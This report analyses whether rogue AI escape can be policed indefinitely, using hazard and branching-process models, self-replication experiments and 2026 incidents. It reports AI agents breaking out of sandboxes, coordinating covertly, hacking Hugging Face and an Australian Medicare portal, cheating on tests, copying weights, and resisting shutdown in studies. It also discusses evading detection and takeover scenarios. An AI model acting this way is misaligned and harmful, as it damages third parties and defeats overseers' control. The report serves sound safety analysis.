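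Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, used Weitzman's result in a forum comment about the survival of civilisation. He thought civilisation was more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state. He argued that the chance of missing that state reduces the expected length of the future by a constant factor, rather than making survival less likely with every passing year. To dismiss a very long future, someone would have to be more than 99% sure that civilisation will never become safe in this way. This is a good argument against projecting one constant risk over a billion years. It is weaker evidence about policing, because Shulman's reasons for expecting safety include aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI and AI police that enforce treaties for billions of years, both of which a sceptic about permanent policing doubts.

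Defenders can be uncertain about the yearly risk and still have no chance of lasting forever. Suppose they consider every constant yearly risk between 0 and 100% equally likely. They should then expect a 1/2 chance of failure in the first year, 1/3 in the second if they survive the first, 1/4 in the third if they survive the second, and so on, by a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. These are the same risks that made failure certain earlier. The defenders rightly become more confident each year, but their chance of lasting forever is zero because they assigned zero probability to the risk being exactly zero when they spread their belief evenly.

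The 95% figure assumes only two possibilities. If the defenders add a third, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and start with equal odds on all three, then 300 years without failure will nearly rule out the 1% risk. But they should still put about 48% on 1 in 10,000 and only about 50% on the safe case. They would need around 30,000 years without failure to rule out 1 in 10,000 as firmly as 300 years would rule out 1%. This reasoning also assumes that the defenders face the same test throughout. Three centuries of success against weak rogue AIs would be weak evidence about the next century if rogue AIs became much stronger.

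### How long does policing have to last?

Policing does not have to last literally forever. Sandberg and Armstrong note that matter may eventually become too unstable to store any information, after which no plan could continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count humanity as having survived if it avoids every human-made catastrophe until a natural one ends it.

Whether failure is certain over infinite time is also a poor measure of success. A total hazard of 10 is finite, so failure isn't certain, but the chance of survival is only about 1 in 20,000. A constant yearly risk of one in a billion adds up to an infinite total, which makes eventual failure certain, yet it gives a 99.9% chance of lasting a million years. Anyone who would be content with a million years should prefer the constant risk.

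The required reliability changes far more if the world needs policing only for a short time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. Its main figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed. The group's worked example gives a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control in that time, which corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39.

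The same group has suggested capping the risk at 1% a month for each leading company. Gan allows at most 30 months for the whole period, so that a rival doesn't catch up. For one company, the cap would keep the total hazard below 0.3 and the chance of catastrophe below about 26%. In the plan he studies most closely, a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research. It then repeats the full-speed schedule with a smaller share of its growing supply of chips and uses the rest for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. These figures depend on judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

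A limit on monthly risk that is tolerable for 30 months would be disastrous if kept permanently. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 12 over a century, which leaves a chance of survival of about 6 in a million.

Gan adds up the risk only until AI reaches the level of top experts, but the danger could continue after that. Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, he separates the risk from each advance from the risk that capable models pose by existing. If AI eventually stops improving, there will be no new advances to add risk, but a rogue lineage could still arise from existing models. Policing would be temporary only if something also removed that danger, or reduced it fast enough to keep the total risk finite.

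Defenders wouldn't have to know when that would happen, because they would only have to hold out until it did. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the danger ends for good and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic escape. The danger is then ten times as likely to end as to cause a catastrophe, so the defenders have about a 91% chance of outlasting it. If the two chances were swapped, they would have about a 9% chance.

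## Is one escaped AI enough to cause a catastrophe?

An escape is only the first step towards a catastrophe. To end human control of the future, the escaped AI must also make enough copies of itself in enough places that a few unlucky shutdowns won't wipe them all out. The AI and its copies then have to gain control of large resources and use them to do irreversible harm. Defenders can stop them at any stage. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, places three recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of the institute's scale for loss of control. The models had broken through their limits and acted on real systems without permission, which is still far from a catastrophic escape.

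The chance that one attempt ends in catastrophe is the product of four chances: that the AI escapes, that an escaped lineage gets established, that an established lineage grows large, and that a large one does irreversible harm. Suppose these are 1 in 100, 1 in 20, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Then one attempt in 200 million ends in catastrophe. This is half the rate that defenders could tolerate in the earlier example of 10,000 attempts a year, even though a hundred AIs would escape every year.

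These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate because each must cover only the lineages that passed the previous stage, which will tend to be the most capable. Suppose 1 attempt in 10,000 comes from an exceptionally able AI with an even chance of passing each stage. Such an AI succeeds one time in 16, so these rare attempts alone bring the overall chance to about 1 in 160,000, more than a thousand times the risk from ordinary attempts.

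### Dying out or getting established

Mathematicians can model the early stages of a lineage as a *branching process*, in which each copy independently makes a random number of new copies before defenders remove it. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before removal.

If R is 0.9, a lineage that starts with one copy has on average 0.9 copies in the next generation, 0.81 in the one after, and 0.9^n after n generations. The chance that any copy is left can't exceed this average, so it is at most about 0.5% after 50 generations and keeps falling towards zero. Any lineage with R below 1 is therefore certain to die out. Counting the original, it has an average of 1/(1 − R) copies in total, which is ten when R is 0.9.

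If R is above 1, the lineage may grow without limit or die out by chance while it is small. Let x be the chance that it dies out. The lineage dies out only if every new copy made by the first one founds a branch that also dies out. If the first copy makes k new ones, the chance of that is x^k, and averaging over the possible values of k gives an equation for x. When a copy has many independent opportunities to reproduce, each with a small chance of success, k follows a Poisson distribution and the equation becomes x = e^(−R(1 − x)), where x is the smallest solution.

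At R = 2, for example, the first copy has a 13.5% chance of making no copies. The chance that the lineage has died out is 17.7% by the second generation and 19.3% by the third, and it levels off at about 20%. A lineage that survives its first few generations will probably have so many copies that they are very unlikely to all fail by chance.

| R | Chance that one lineage dies out | Chance that at least one of 10 escapes gets established | Chance that at least one of 100 does |
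|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.01 | 98% | 18% | 86% |
| 1.1 | 82% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 99.98% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 20% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A small difference in R can therefore determine whether small escapes are harmless or disastrous. If R is 0.99, even a thousand escapes would all die out. If R is 1.1, most would still die out, which defenders might take as proof that their methods work, but one escape a year would produce an established lineage after about six years on average. Preventing half of the escapes would double that wait, while pushing R below 1 would keep any lineage from becoming established.

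The 82% and 20% depend on the Poisson assumption. If a few copies do most of the copying, a lineage is more likely to die out at the same R. For example, if one copy in ten finds a badly guarded data centre and makes twenty new copies, while the other nine make none, R is still 2 but the lineage dies out about 92% of the time. Even then, at least one of a hundred such escapes would almost certainly become established.

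### When R below 1 is not enough

Even if every lineage dies out, new ones may keep arriving. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) models a rogue population that would shrink on its own, but escapes from authorised AI systems keep adding to it. If each rogue copy leaves 0.9 successors on average (R = 0.9) and ten new escapes happen in each generation, the rogue population settles at about a hundred copies. If the authorised population grows and the escape rate per system stays the same, the rogue population eventually grows as fast as the authorised one, even though R is still below 1.

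These copies could do damage, and they also give the lineage more chances to change. Suppose one new copy in 10,000 is an altered version with an R of 2. At R = 0.9, a lineage makes nine new copies on average before it dies out, so a little under one lineage in a thousand produces the altered version. That version then has an 80% chance of getting established. With ten escapes a year, the first altered version would get established after more than a century on average, which is a short time if defenders have to police AI forever.

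Cadotte also shows that two lineages can each decline alone but grow when they meet. One might be good at stealing passwords and the other at finding unused chips. Suppose each copy makes on average 0.5 copies of its own kind and helps the other lineage make 0.6 more. Each lineage has an R of 0.5 alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Testing one AI on an otherwise clean network would not reveal this growth.

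R depends on how often a copy tries to reproduce, how often it succeeds and how long it survives. If a copy tries once a day, succeeds one time in ten and survives for eight days, R is 0.8. If it survives for twenty days, R is 2. Defenders can lower R by making each attempt harder or by removing copies sooner. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar formula for a different kind of spread, in which one AI agent passes on text that leads another to misbehave, without any copying of weights. In the simplest version, R is the number of agents that a rogue agent passes text to before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that each of them turns rogue. If R is below 1, the expected size of an outbreak is finite, but if R is above 1, a single rogue agent has some chance of starting a very large one.

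### Growth before anyone notices

Defenders can't remove a lineage they don't know about. If the population doubles every T days and defenders take D days to notice it, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) before they can respond. A lineage that doubles weekly grows about 20-fold if defenders notice it after 30 days, about 380-fold after 60 days, and about 7,400-fold after 90 days. Faster copying has the same effect as slower detection. A lineage that doubled every three days would grow about a millionfold in 60 days.

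Nobody knows how long the delay would be for a rogue lineage trying to hide. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a report on using public information to detect a loss of control, describes a hypothetical case in which a research agent at a major AI laboratory spends several weeks requesting extra computing power in ways that look legitimate. It uses stolen credentials to send copies of its weights to outside cloud services. By the time researchers notice the unusual use of resources and try to isolate the agent, several copies are already running elsewhere.

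Defenders may also notice the damage before they know the cause. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a crisis exercise in which players advised the president about a cyberattack and learned about a week later, in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Real incidents can be shorter. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the actions Hugging Face later reconstructed ran from 9 to 13 July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. A population that doubles weekly grows by less than two thirds in five days.

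Defenders can still eliminate a population of rogue AIs that they detect late. A population that doubles weekly grows by about 10% a day, so it will shrink if defenders find and remove more than about 9.4% of the copies each day. If they discover 380 copies and remove 20% a day, the average number left falls below one after about seven weeks. If they had discovered the lineage a month earlier, with about 20 copies, it would have taken a little over three weeks. In this simple model, delay makes the clean-up longer and more costly, but success depends on the removal rate.

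The model leaves out the possibility that copies become harder to remove as their number grows. A hundred copies might run on stolen accounts that a few companies can close. A hundred thousand might have enough money to pay people to run hardware for them, or enough computing power to find new security flaws faster than defenders repair them. The daily removal rate could then fall below 9.4% once the lineage reached a certain size. Detection speed matters most if such a size exists and a lineage can reach it within the delay, because the delay would then decide the outcome.

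### What limits growth

Most computers are unsuitable for a rogue AI lineage. Older internet worms could run on almost any machine they infected, but a large AI model needs expensive chips with a lot of memory, and the strongest models may not fit on a single server with eight such chips. A lineage can make more copies by using smaller or compressed models, but those copies are usually less capable.

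An agent that rents its model from a commercial provider has an additional weakness. It can easily copy its instructions and memory to a new machine, but the provider can cut off every copy it recognises. A lineage with its own weights, whether stolen or freely published, doesn't have this weakness.

Money limits growth too. If a copy earns $1,000 a month and costs $500 to run, its surplus pays for one more copy each month, and the population doubles monthly. If each copy earns $400, a lineage with no other funding will shrink even if nobody hunts it. Earnings per copy will probably fall as the population grows, because the copies compete for the same freelance work or victims. Growth then stops when the average copy earns just enough to pay for its own replacement.

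The lineage also has to maintain its copies. Hardware fails, accounts expire and software updates break things, so some copies disappear without any action by defenders. At a larger scale, electricity and the supply of new chips become constraints. A lineage that depends on the human economy can't survive wrecking it until it can keep power stations and chip factories working, with robots or with people who cooperate. Growth alone may therefore not lead to irreversible harm, and a large rogue population might remain an expensive nuisance for years, like organised crime.

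But a limit on growth doesn't eliminate an established lineage. If computing power and money limit it to 10,000 copies, chance losses will very rarely eliminate all of them, because the expected time until such a population dies out rises roughly exponentially with its size. Defenders would have to find something the copies have in common, such as a flaw or a payment service.

### How large could a rogue population get?

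METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, treats two developments as the main precursors of an AI takeover. One is *rogue replication*, in which AI systems can get the resources they need to run independently of humans, keep those resources, and evade shutdown. The other is AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication found no decisive barrier to large rogue populations, though its authors disagreed about how likely such populations were. Many smaller barriers could still together keep R below 1.

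*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once a self-sustaining population is loose in an open network of agents that belong to many organisations, no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere, which is one reason a large population might last. Before an escape, an organisation that deploys agents can cap their number, resources and total spending, or use models too weak to replicate on their own.

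METR's later assessments were more reassuring, but they were about the AI of their time, and agents have improved since. In November 2025, METR judged that if progress stayed on trend, rogue replication was very unlikely for OpenAI models developed over the next six months, a period that has now ended. It reasoned that an agent in the wild would have to avoid fraud investigators and the police while running complex operations, and that AI agents did much worse in messy real conditions than on tests. Some could solve programming problems that take a person an hour and still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

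METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the models could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The agents were notably weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an opponent would do. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

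These findings concern AI inside companies, and R in the branching process might be higher or lower on the open internet. Copying is easier inside a company, because a rogue agent already has powerful chips and the weights of the best model close at hand, while outside it has to find both. But removal is also easier inside, because a company can read its own logs and unplug its own servers, and nobody can do this for every computer in the world.

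Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, makes the sceptical case from computer security. He grants that an AI agent might earn money. The reward for reporting one security flaw can reach tens of thousands of dollars, enough to rent computing power for several months, and the average ransomware payment in 2024 was about $5 million. But he expects honest work would pay only for running existing models, not training new ones. Crime might pay for both, but it would attract police and security researchers. The agent could avoid paying for computing power by breaking into computers, if it could find flaws and exploit them reliably.

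Rohlf drew on the history of worms, which were common until the 2010s and could reach a double-digit percentage of internet hosts within hours. They became rarer because software became harder to exploit, companies repaired flaws more quickly and organised to stop outbreaks, and the machines on the internet became more varied. Attackers also came to see good security flaws as too valuable to use on a worm, which is easily detected. Rohlf added that an outside attacker usually can't examine a remote system closely enough to break into it reliably, so human attackers often trick employees instead. He concluded that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term.

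Part of this case depended on the AI of 2024, when Rohlf wrote that no existing model could find and exploit flaws well enough. The Hugging Face break-in shows that this is no longer true. His point about chips has held up better, because a stolen laptop account still can't run a leading model. The worm record is mixed evidence. Some of the defences he lists would also slow a rogue AI, and he expects AI to strengthen them. But the stealth that the criminals prefer might suit a rogue lineage very well. A quiet lineage copies itself less often, but each copy may survive for longer, and R depends on both the copying rate and the survival time.

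Rohlf and METR disagree less than they seem to. A barrier can make rogue replication extremely unlikely for a few years without being decisive, and the argument from cumulative risk covers a much longer period. The cost of chips and the difficulty of breaking into systems would answer that argument only if they kept R below 1 permanently, even as models become more efficient and computers more powerful. Rohlf doesn't claim they will, and he allows that future models may get significantly better at finding flaws.

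### Breaking out among rivals

So far, this report has treated a rogue lineage as many fairly ordinary agents. Many people worry more about a single escape by the world's most capable AI, which might establish itself on its first attempt. Fictional scenarios of this kind of escape differ mainly in what the AI encounters after it gets out.

In some scenarios, nobody notices the escape. In one of these, the rogue copies on the internet secretly work with another copy that remains inside the company, where it continues to improve at the company's expense. This would avoid most of the resource problem that Rohlf raises, since the AI's research would take place in the company's data centre. In another scenario, a rogue AI spreads to a billion devices through a flaw in a widely used operating system. Governments try to lock down the internet, but this causes a global recession and leaves many of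 the infected networks running.

In other scenarios, the world gets a warning because weak AIs leak onto the internet first. They cause trouble, and governments respond by guarding computing power more closely, which leaves later rogue AIs less room to grow. In another, a leading model escapes in plain view after weaker rogue AIs have been around for more than a year. Its developer might send modified copies of it to hunt it down, and the escaped AI might lie low to avoid provoking a worldwide shutdown of AI chips.

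These stories show which assumptions matter, though they are not forecasts. When the rogue AI wins quickly, it usually has a large advantage in ability, has robots or human helpers to act for it in the physical world, and faces no comparable AI, as in the Washington exercise.

Rivals matter because control depends on relative size. Suppose a rogue lineage has one thousandth of the world's AI computing power and loyal systems of equal ability have the rest. If both sides grow at the same rate, the lineage stays at one thousandth however large it becomes. If it doubles in size relative to the others every month, it reaches half of the total in about ten months. Defenders would have that long to slow it down, provided they could detect it. Having half of the computing power would not guarantee the lineage control, but it might do irreversible harm with far less, for example by starting a pandemic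 against which people had no defence.

An escape by the leading model is most dangerous just after that model has moved ahead, when its rivals are weakest by comparison. A few months later, defenders may have models as good as the one that escaped, while the escaped AI has to find the resources to improve itself. A rogue AI in hiding would then become less of a threat each year, unless it could steal the newer models or copy what made them better.

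## What do experiments and incidents show so far?

As of December 2026, nobody has reported a rogue AI lineage that sustained itself. But researchers have tested several of the abilities such a lineage would need, and AI agents have broken into outside computer systems without being told to. The experiments mostly test whether AI can copy itself, while most of the incidents involve AI getting out of the environment it was meant to stay in. There is almost no evidence about what would happen after an AI had done both.

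### Experiments on self-copying

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported an early experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai. They connected two freely available models to software that let them run commands, told each to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device", and gave no further help. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B produced a separate working copy in nine of ten trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B did so in five. Neither model ever refused. In one of the cruder failures, the agent shut down its own model because of a suspected conflict between two programs.

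The result is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers told each model to copy itself, and gave it its own files and a machine with enough powerful chips to run two copies. A rogue AI would have to obtain the machine, and often the files too. The experiment therefore tested only one step of an escape, installing the copy. It also suggests that a test's result can depend heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI and Google had rated their own, stronger models at the lowest risk level for self-replication. Pan and colleagues used much the same method but prompted the models they tested to plan in more detail.

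In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, a set of tests that splits replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing them on other computers, and staying there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An agent that succeeded on only 7% of independent attempts would meet this standard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but had more varied results on the other parts.

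The institute scored each task separately, whereas a real escape would require an agent to complete a series of them. Still, replication ability rose quickly on the institute's measure, from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade appear to be the first to combine hacking and copying in a single run. Their agent had to find a weakness in a website, use it to take over the server, copy a model and its agent software there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered questions. The researchers gave the agent a lot of help. They told it what to do and which server to attack, planted one easy weakness, installed no defences, left a password within reach, and made sure the server had suitable chips.

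The commercial models in the test had no access to their own weights, so they copied a freely available Qwen model instead. These were their results, leaving out the runs in which a model refused:

| Model | Released | Runs | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
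| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

Models with public weights copied themselves. The small Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single powerful chip, succeeded in 33% of runs. In another test, researchers gave it one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy copied itself to Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to India. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without further human help.

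These figures allow a rough estimate of whether such a lineage could sustain itself. When Air and colleagues ran a longer chain with a larger Qwen model, about 6% of the third-round runs succeeded, again leaving out refusals. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to leave one working successor. If each attempt took an hour, 17 attempts would take less than a day, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure Air and colleagues cite. The lineage might well grow if there were plenty of unguarded servers with the right chips. Air and colleagues did not test finding such servers, which they think is probably the main obstacle in the real world.

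In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore quotes security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly expected even a medium level of monitoring to make a big difference, because an intruder who sends 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step is very easy to notice. This argument is strong for ordinary companies but weaker for the servers with AI chips that a self-replicating lineage would need, because large model files are normal traffic there.

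### Would a model try?

All these experiments measured ability, because the researchers told the models to copy themselves. Other studies tested whether models would do it unprompted. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of computers and came under operational pressure. In another study, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents about a plan to make it comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5%.

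Such results depend heavily on the set-up. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Google DeepMind had traced earlier findings of blackmail and other resistance to shutdown largely to prompts that stressed how important the goal was. It also described a Berkeley study in which a model moved another model's weights to a different server, although the prompt did not mention protecting that model. The UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests.

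In the argument from cumulative risk, defenders would face fewer escape attempts if models were less willing to escape. The number probably wouldn't fall to zero, because a person can always tell a model with public weights to copy itself.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on how well each measured what it set out to measure and whether its results would carry over to the real world. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the results of a later study by the Fudan group conflicted with those of RepliBench. They collected studies only up to August 2025, so the rating leaves out Palisade's work, which would probably have changed it. A more lasting finding is that none of the studies scored high on realism. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible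 research on the most dangerous abilities may never score high. Releasing a self-copying AI on the internet to see how long it lasts, for example, would be irresponsible.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Real incidents provide some of the realism that experiments lack. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release, and had cut many of their agents off from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways around both restrictions. One left a message for the others on 12 May, and one reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the staff who dealt with it did not grasp its significance. They had rebuilt the affected system by 8 July, and agents got back onto the internet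 the same day.

OpenAI was by then testing the models' hacking ability again, without the safeguards it applies to released products. Agents stuck on a task looked for the answers elsewhere, and some broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The agents were cheating on a test, not trying to survive or multiply. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents judged the intrusion unethical and refused to join in.

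Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with spotting the attack. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran a freely available model on its own computers and did the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July and that their access ended on 13 July.

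Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had stopped the agents in about two and a half days, while OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to recognise what its own agents were doing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an OpenAI security engineer admitted at a conference that staff had learned of this second breakout only from Hugging Face's announcement.

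### Other incidents in 2026

More cases came out over the following months, often late. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. In September, Fortune (2026) reported 12 more affected websites. Nolan (2026) described an earlier episode in which a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed that episode only after Reuters had reported it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that it had historically treated misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intend) largely as a research question.

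On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six cases from the previous six months. A month later it disclosed four more. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, noted that OpenAI rated two of the new cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

An OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI told the agency responsible 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public about two weeks after that. The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI found no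 evidence that it had reached any patient's records. Part of the delay arose within the government, where Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found emails and texts revealing delays and worries.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported three similar cases in which Anthropic's models hacked outside companies during tests, all because a contractor had set up the tests incorrectly. The same contractor had mistakenly given internet access to a social network company's model. These incidents show, on a small scale, how several defenders can share a weakness when they rely on the same contractor.

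According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both developers later published reports admitting that their incidents had gone further than they first disclosed. They blamed much of the trouble on minor operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on difficult or even impossible tasks that led agents to cheat.

None of these incidents is known to have involved a model starting to copy itself outside authorised control, let alone a self-sustaining rogue lineage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face controlled outside machines, but no agents left OpenAI's network, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). OpenAI could therefore end the attack by stopping its own test runs, which would not work against a lineage with copies elsewhere.

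Even so, the intrusion weakens one criticism of Palisade's experiment, which is that its agents copied themselves without facing real defences. OpenAI's agents got past the real defences of two technology companies, although they did not copy themselves. Nobody has yet seen an AI do both, but nothing in the evidence suggests that doing so is far beyond current models.

### What a clean record can prove

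No catastrophic escape has happened so far, but how reassuring that is depends on how many attempts have failed. Suppose each attempt has the same unknown chance q of success, and n independent attempts have all failed. As with yearly risks, the chance of n failures in a row is close to e^(−nq), which equals 5% when nq is about 3. If q were larger than 3/n, that chance would be less than 5%, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on q.

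After 100 clean trials the bound is 3%, and after a million it is 3 in a million. The earlier example of policing for a thousand years required that fewer than 1 attempt in 100 million succeed. To show that, defenders would need about 300 million clean trials, which would take 30,000 years at 10,000 attempts a year.

The 3/n figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, so the true rate could be far lower, or even zero. Defenders may have other reasons to think it is, such as a good understanding of why attempts fail, but they can't establish this from the record alone.

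The trials also have to be independent. The 1,200 or so agents in OpenAI's test shared what they found, and one agent's discovery let others through, so they don't count as 1,200 separate trials. If attempts come in groups of a thousand that succeed or fail together, 300 million failures amount to only 300,000 trials, and the bound becomes 1 in 100,000, a thousand times weaker.

The greatest difficulty is that the AI models keep changing. In Palisade's test, GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 runs that it did not refuse, which gives an upper bound of about 3.5% on its success rate. Four months later OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which succeeded in 33% of its runs. The calculation was correct but applied only to GPT-5.1.

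Suppose that a clearly stronger generation of AI appears every six months and that the old generation's failures reveal nothing about the new one. With 10,000 attempts a year, defenders would see only 5,000 by each generation. Their upper bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds would never fall below about 1 in 1,700, even if every attempt failed for centuries. In practice, an old model's failures are some evidence about newer models, particularly if it was stopped by something that greater ability can't easily overcome, such as a shortage of suitable chips. Its successes are more reliable evidence, because a defence that a weak model has beaten will probably not stop a strong one.

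Delays in detection make the latest part of any record uncertain. If defenders can take 84 days to learn of an intrusion, a record that looks clean in December is more reliable for the period up to September than for the months since. Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe losses of control might be undetectable while they unfold, or impossible to trace to their source.

When there was much less evidence, Salib (2025) argued in *Rogue AI Moves Three Steps Closer* that society can't wait for conclusive proof of the danger, because the proof would be that humans had already lost control of at least one advanced AI. His main reason for not worrying about the models of 2024 was that they could not yet outsmart people. The incidents of 2026 have made that reason much weaker.

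### What near misses add

A catastrophe has to pass through several stages, and defenders can learn from attempts that get only part of the way, but counting these near misses does not by itself make the record stronger evidence of safety. Suppose a million attempts lead to 10,000 escapes, and 500 of the escaped lineages become established, but none grows large. The record as a whole gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on the chance that an attempt leads to a large lineage. Working stage by stage gives 1/100 × 1/20 × 3/500, which is the same bound.

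Near misses can, however, help defenders choose the most useful tests. For example, defenders might put already established lineages on a closed network and watch whether any grew large. If the rates for the earlier stages were reliable, about 150,000 such tests in which no lineage grew large would lower the overall bound to 1 in 100 million. Reaching the same bound with trials that start from the beginning would take 300 million of them. The test lineages would have to be as capable as those that get through the early stages in reality, and the network would have to resemble the internet, so Uuk and colleagues' doubts about realism fully apply here.

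Near misses also show defenders what went wrong, and the Hugging Face case gives evidence both for and against the view that the yearly risk will fall. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software of its public products. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. These are large improvements, though OpenAI measured them against an incident it had already studied closely, and the next one may look different. But closing one escape route reduces the risk only if the remaining routes are harder to find. OpenAI had already fixed its system once, in early July, and the agents found a new way out the day it finished.

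Defenders can learn only from the near misses that someone reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws 24 incidents from public sources: 21 from Anthropic's reports on three of its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Such a list probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how often its agents misbehave.

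## Does escape get harder as defensive AI improves?

The main reason to expect the yearly risk to fall is that the defenders' AI improves too. It can search more software for flaws, watch more networks for stray copies, and help engineers harden the power grids and data centres that a rogue AI would try to control. An AI that could have escaped permanently one year might be harmless a few years later because none of its methods still work.

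The *escape threshold* is the minimum capability a rogue AI needs to achieve a catastrophic escape against the defences in place at the time. The *defensive lead* is the gap between that threshold and the capability of typical rogue AIs. Rogue AIs will probably improve too, so escape gets harder for them only if the threshold rises faster than their capability. The threshold can also fall, for example if a country automates its factories with robots that a rogue AI could control.

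### A simple model of the lead

Nobody has measured a defensive lead, so this model is only an illustration. Rogue AIs differ in ability, and a few will be far more capable than the typical one. Suppose the chance that a rogue AI exceeds the threshold shrinks exponentially as the lead grows, and let one unit of lead be the amount that makes this chance ten times smaller. With m attempts a year and a lead of L units, the yearly hazard rate is about m × 10^(−L). For 10,000 attempts a year and a lead of 7 units, it is about 1 in 1,000.

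| Lead (7 units at the start) | Attempts (10,000 a year at the start) | Yearly hazard rate | Total hazard | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Stays at 1 in 1,000 | infinite | zero |
| Grows by 0.1 units a year | Constant | Falls by 21% a year | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| Grows by 0.1 units a year | Grow by 20% a year | Falls by 5% a year | 0.02 | 98% |
| Grows by 0.1 units a year | Grow by 30% a year | Rises by 3% a year | infinite | zero |

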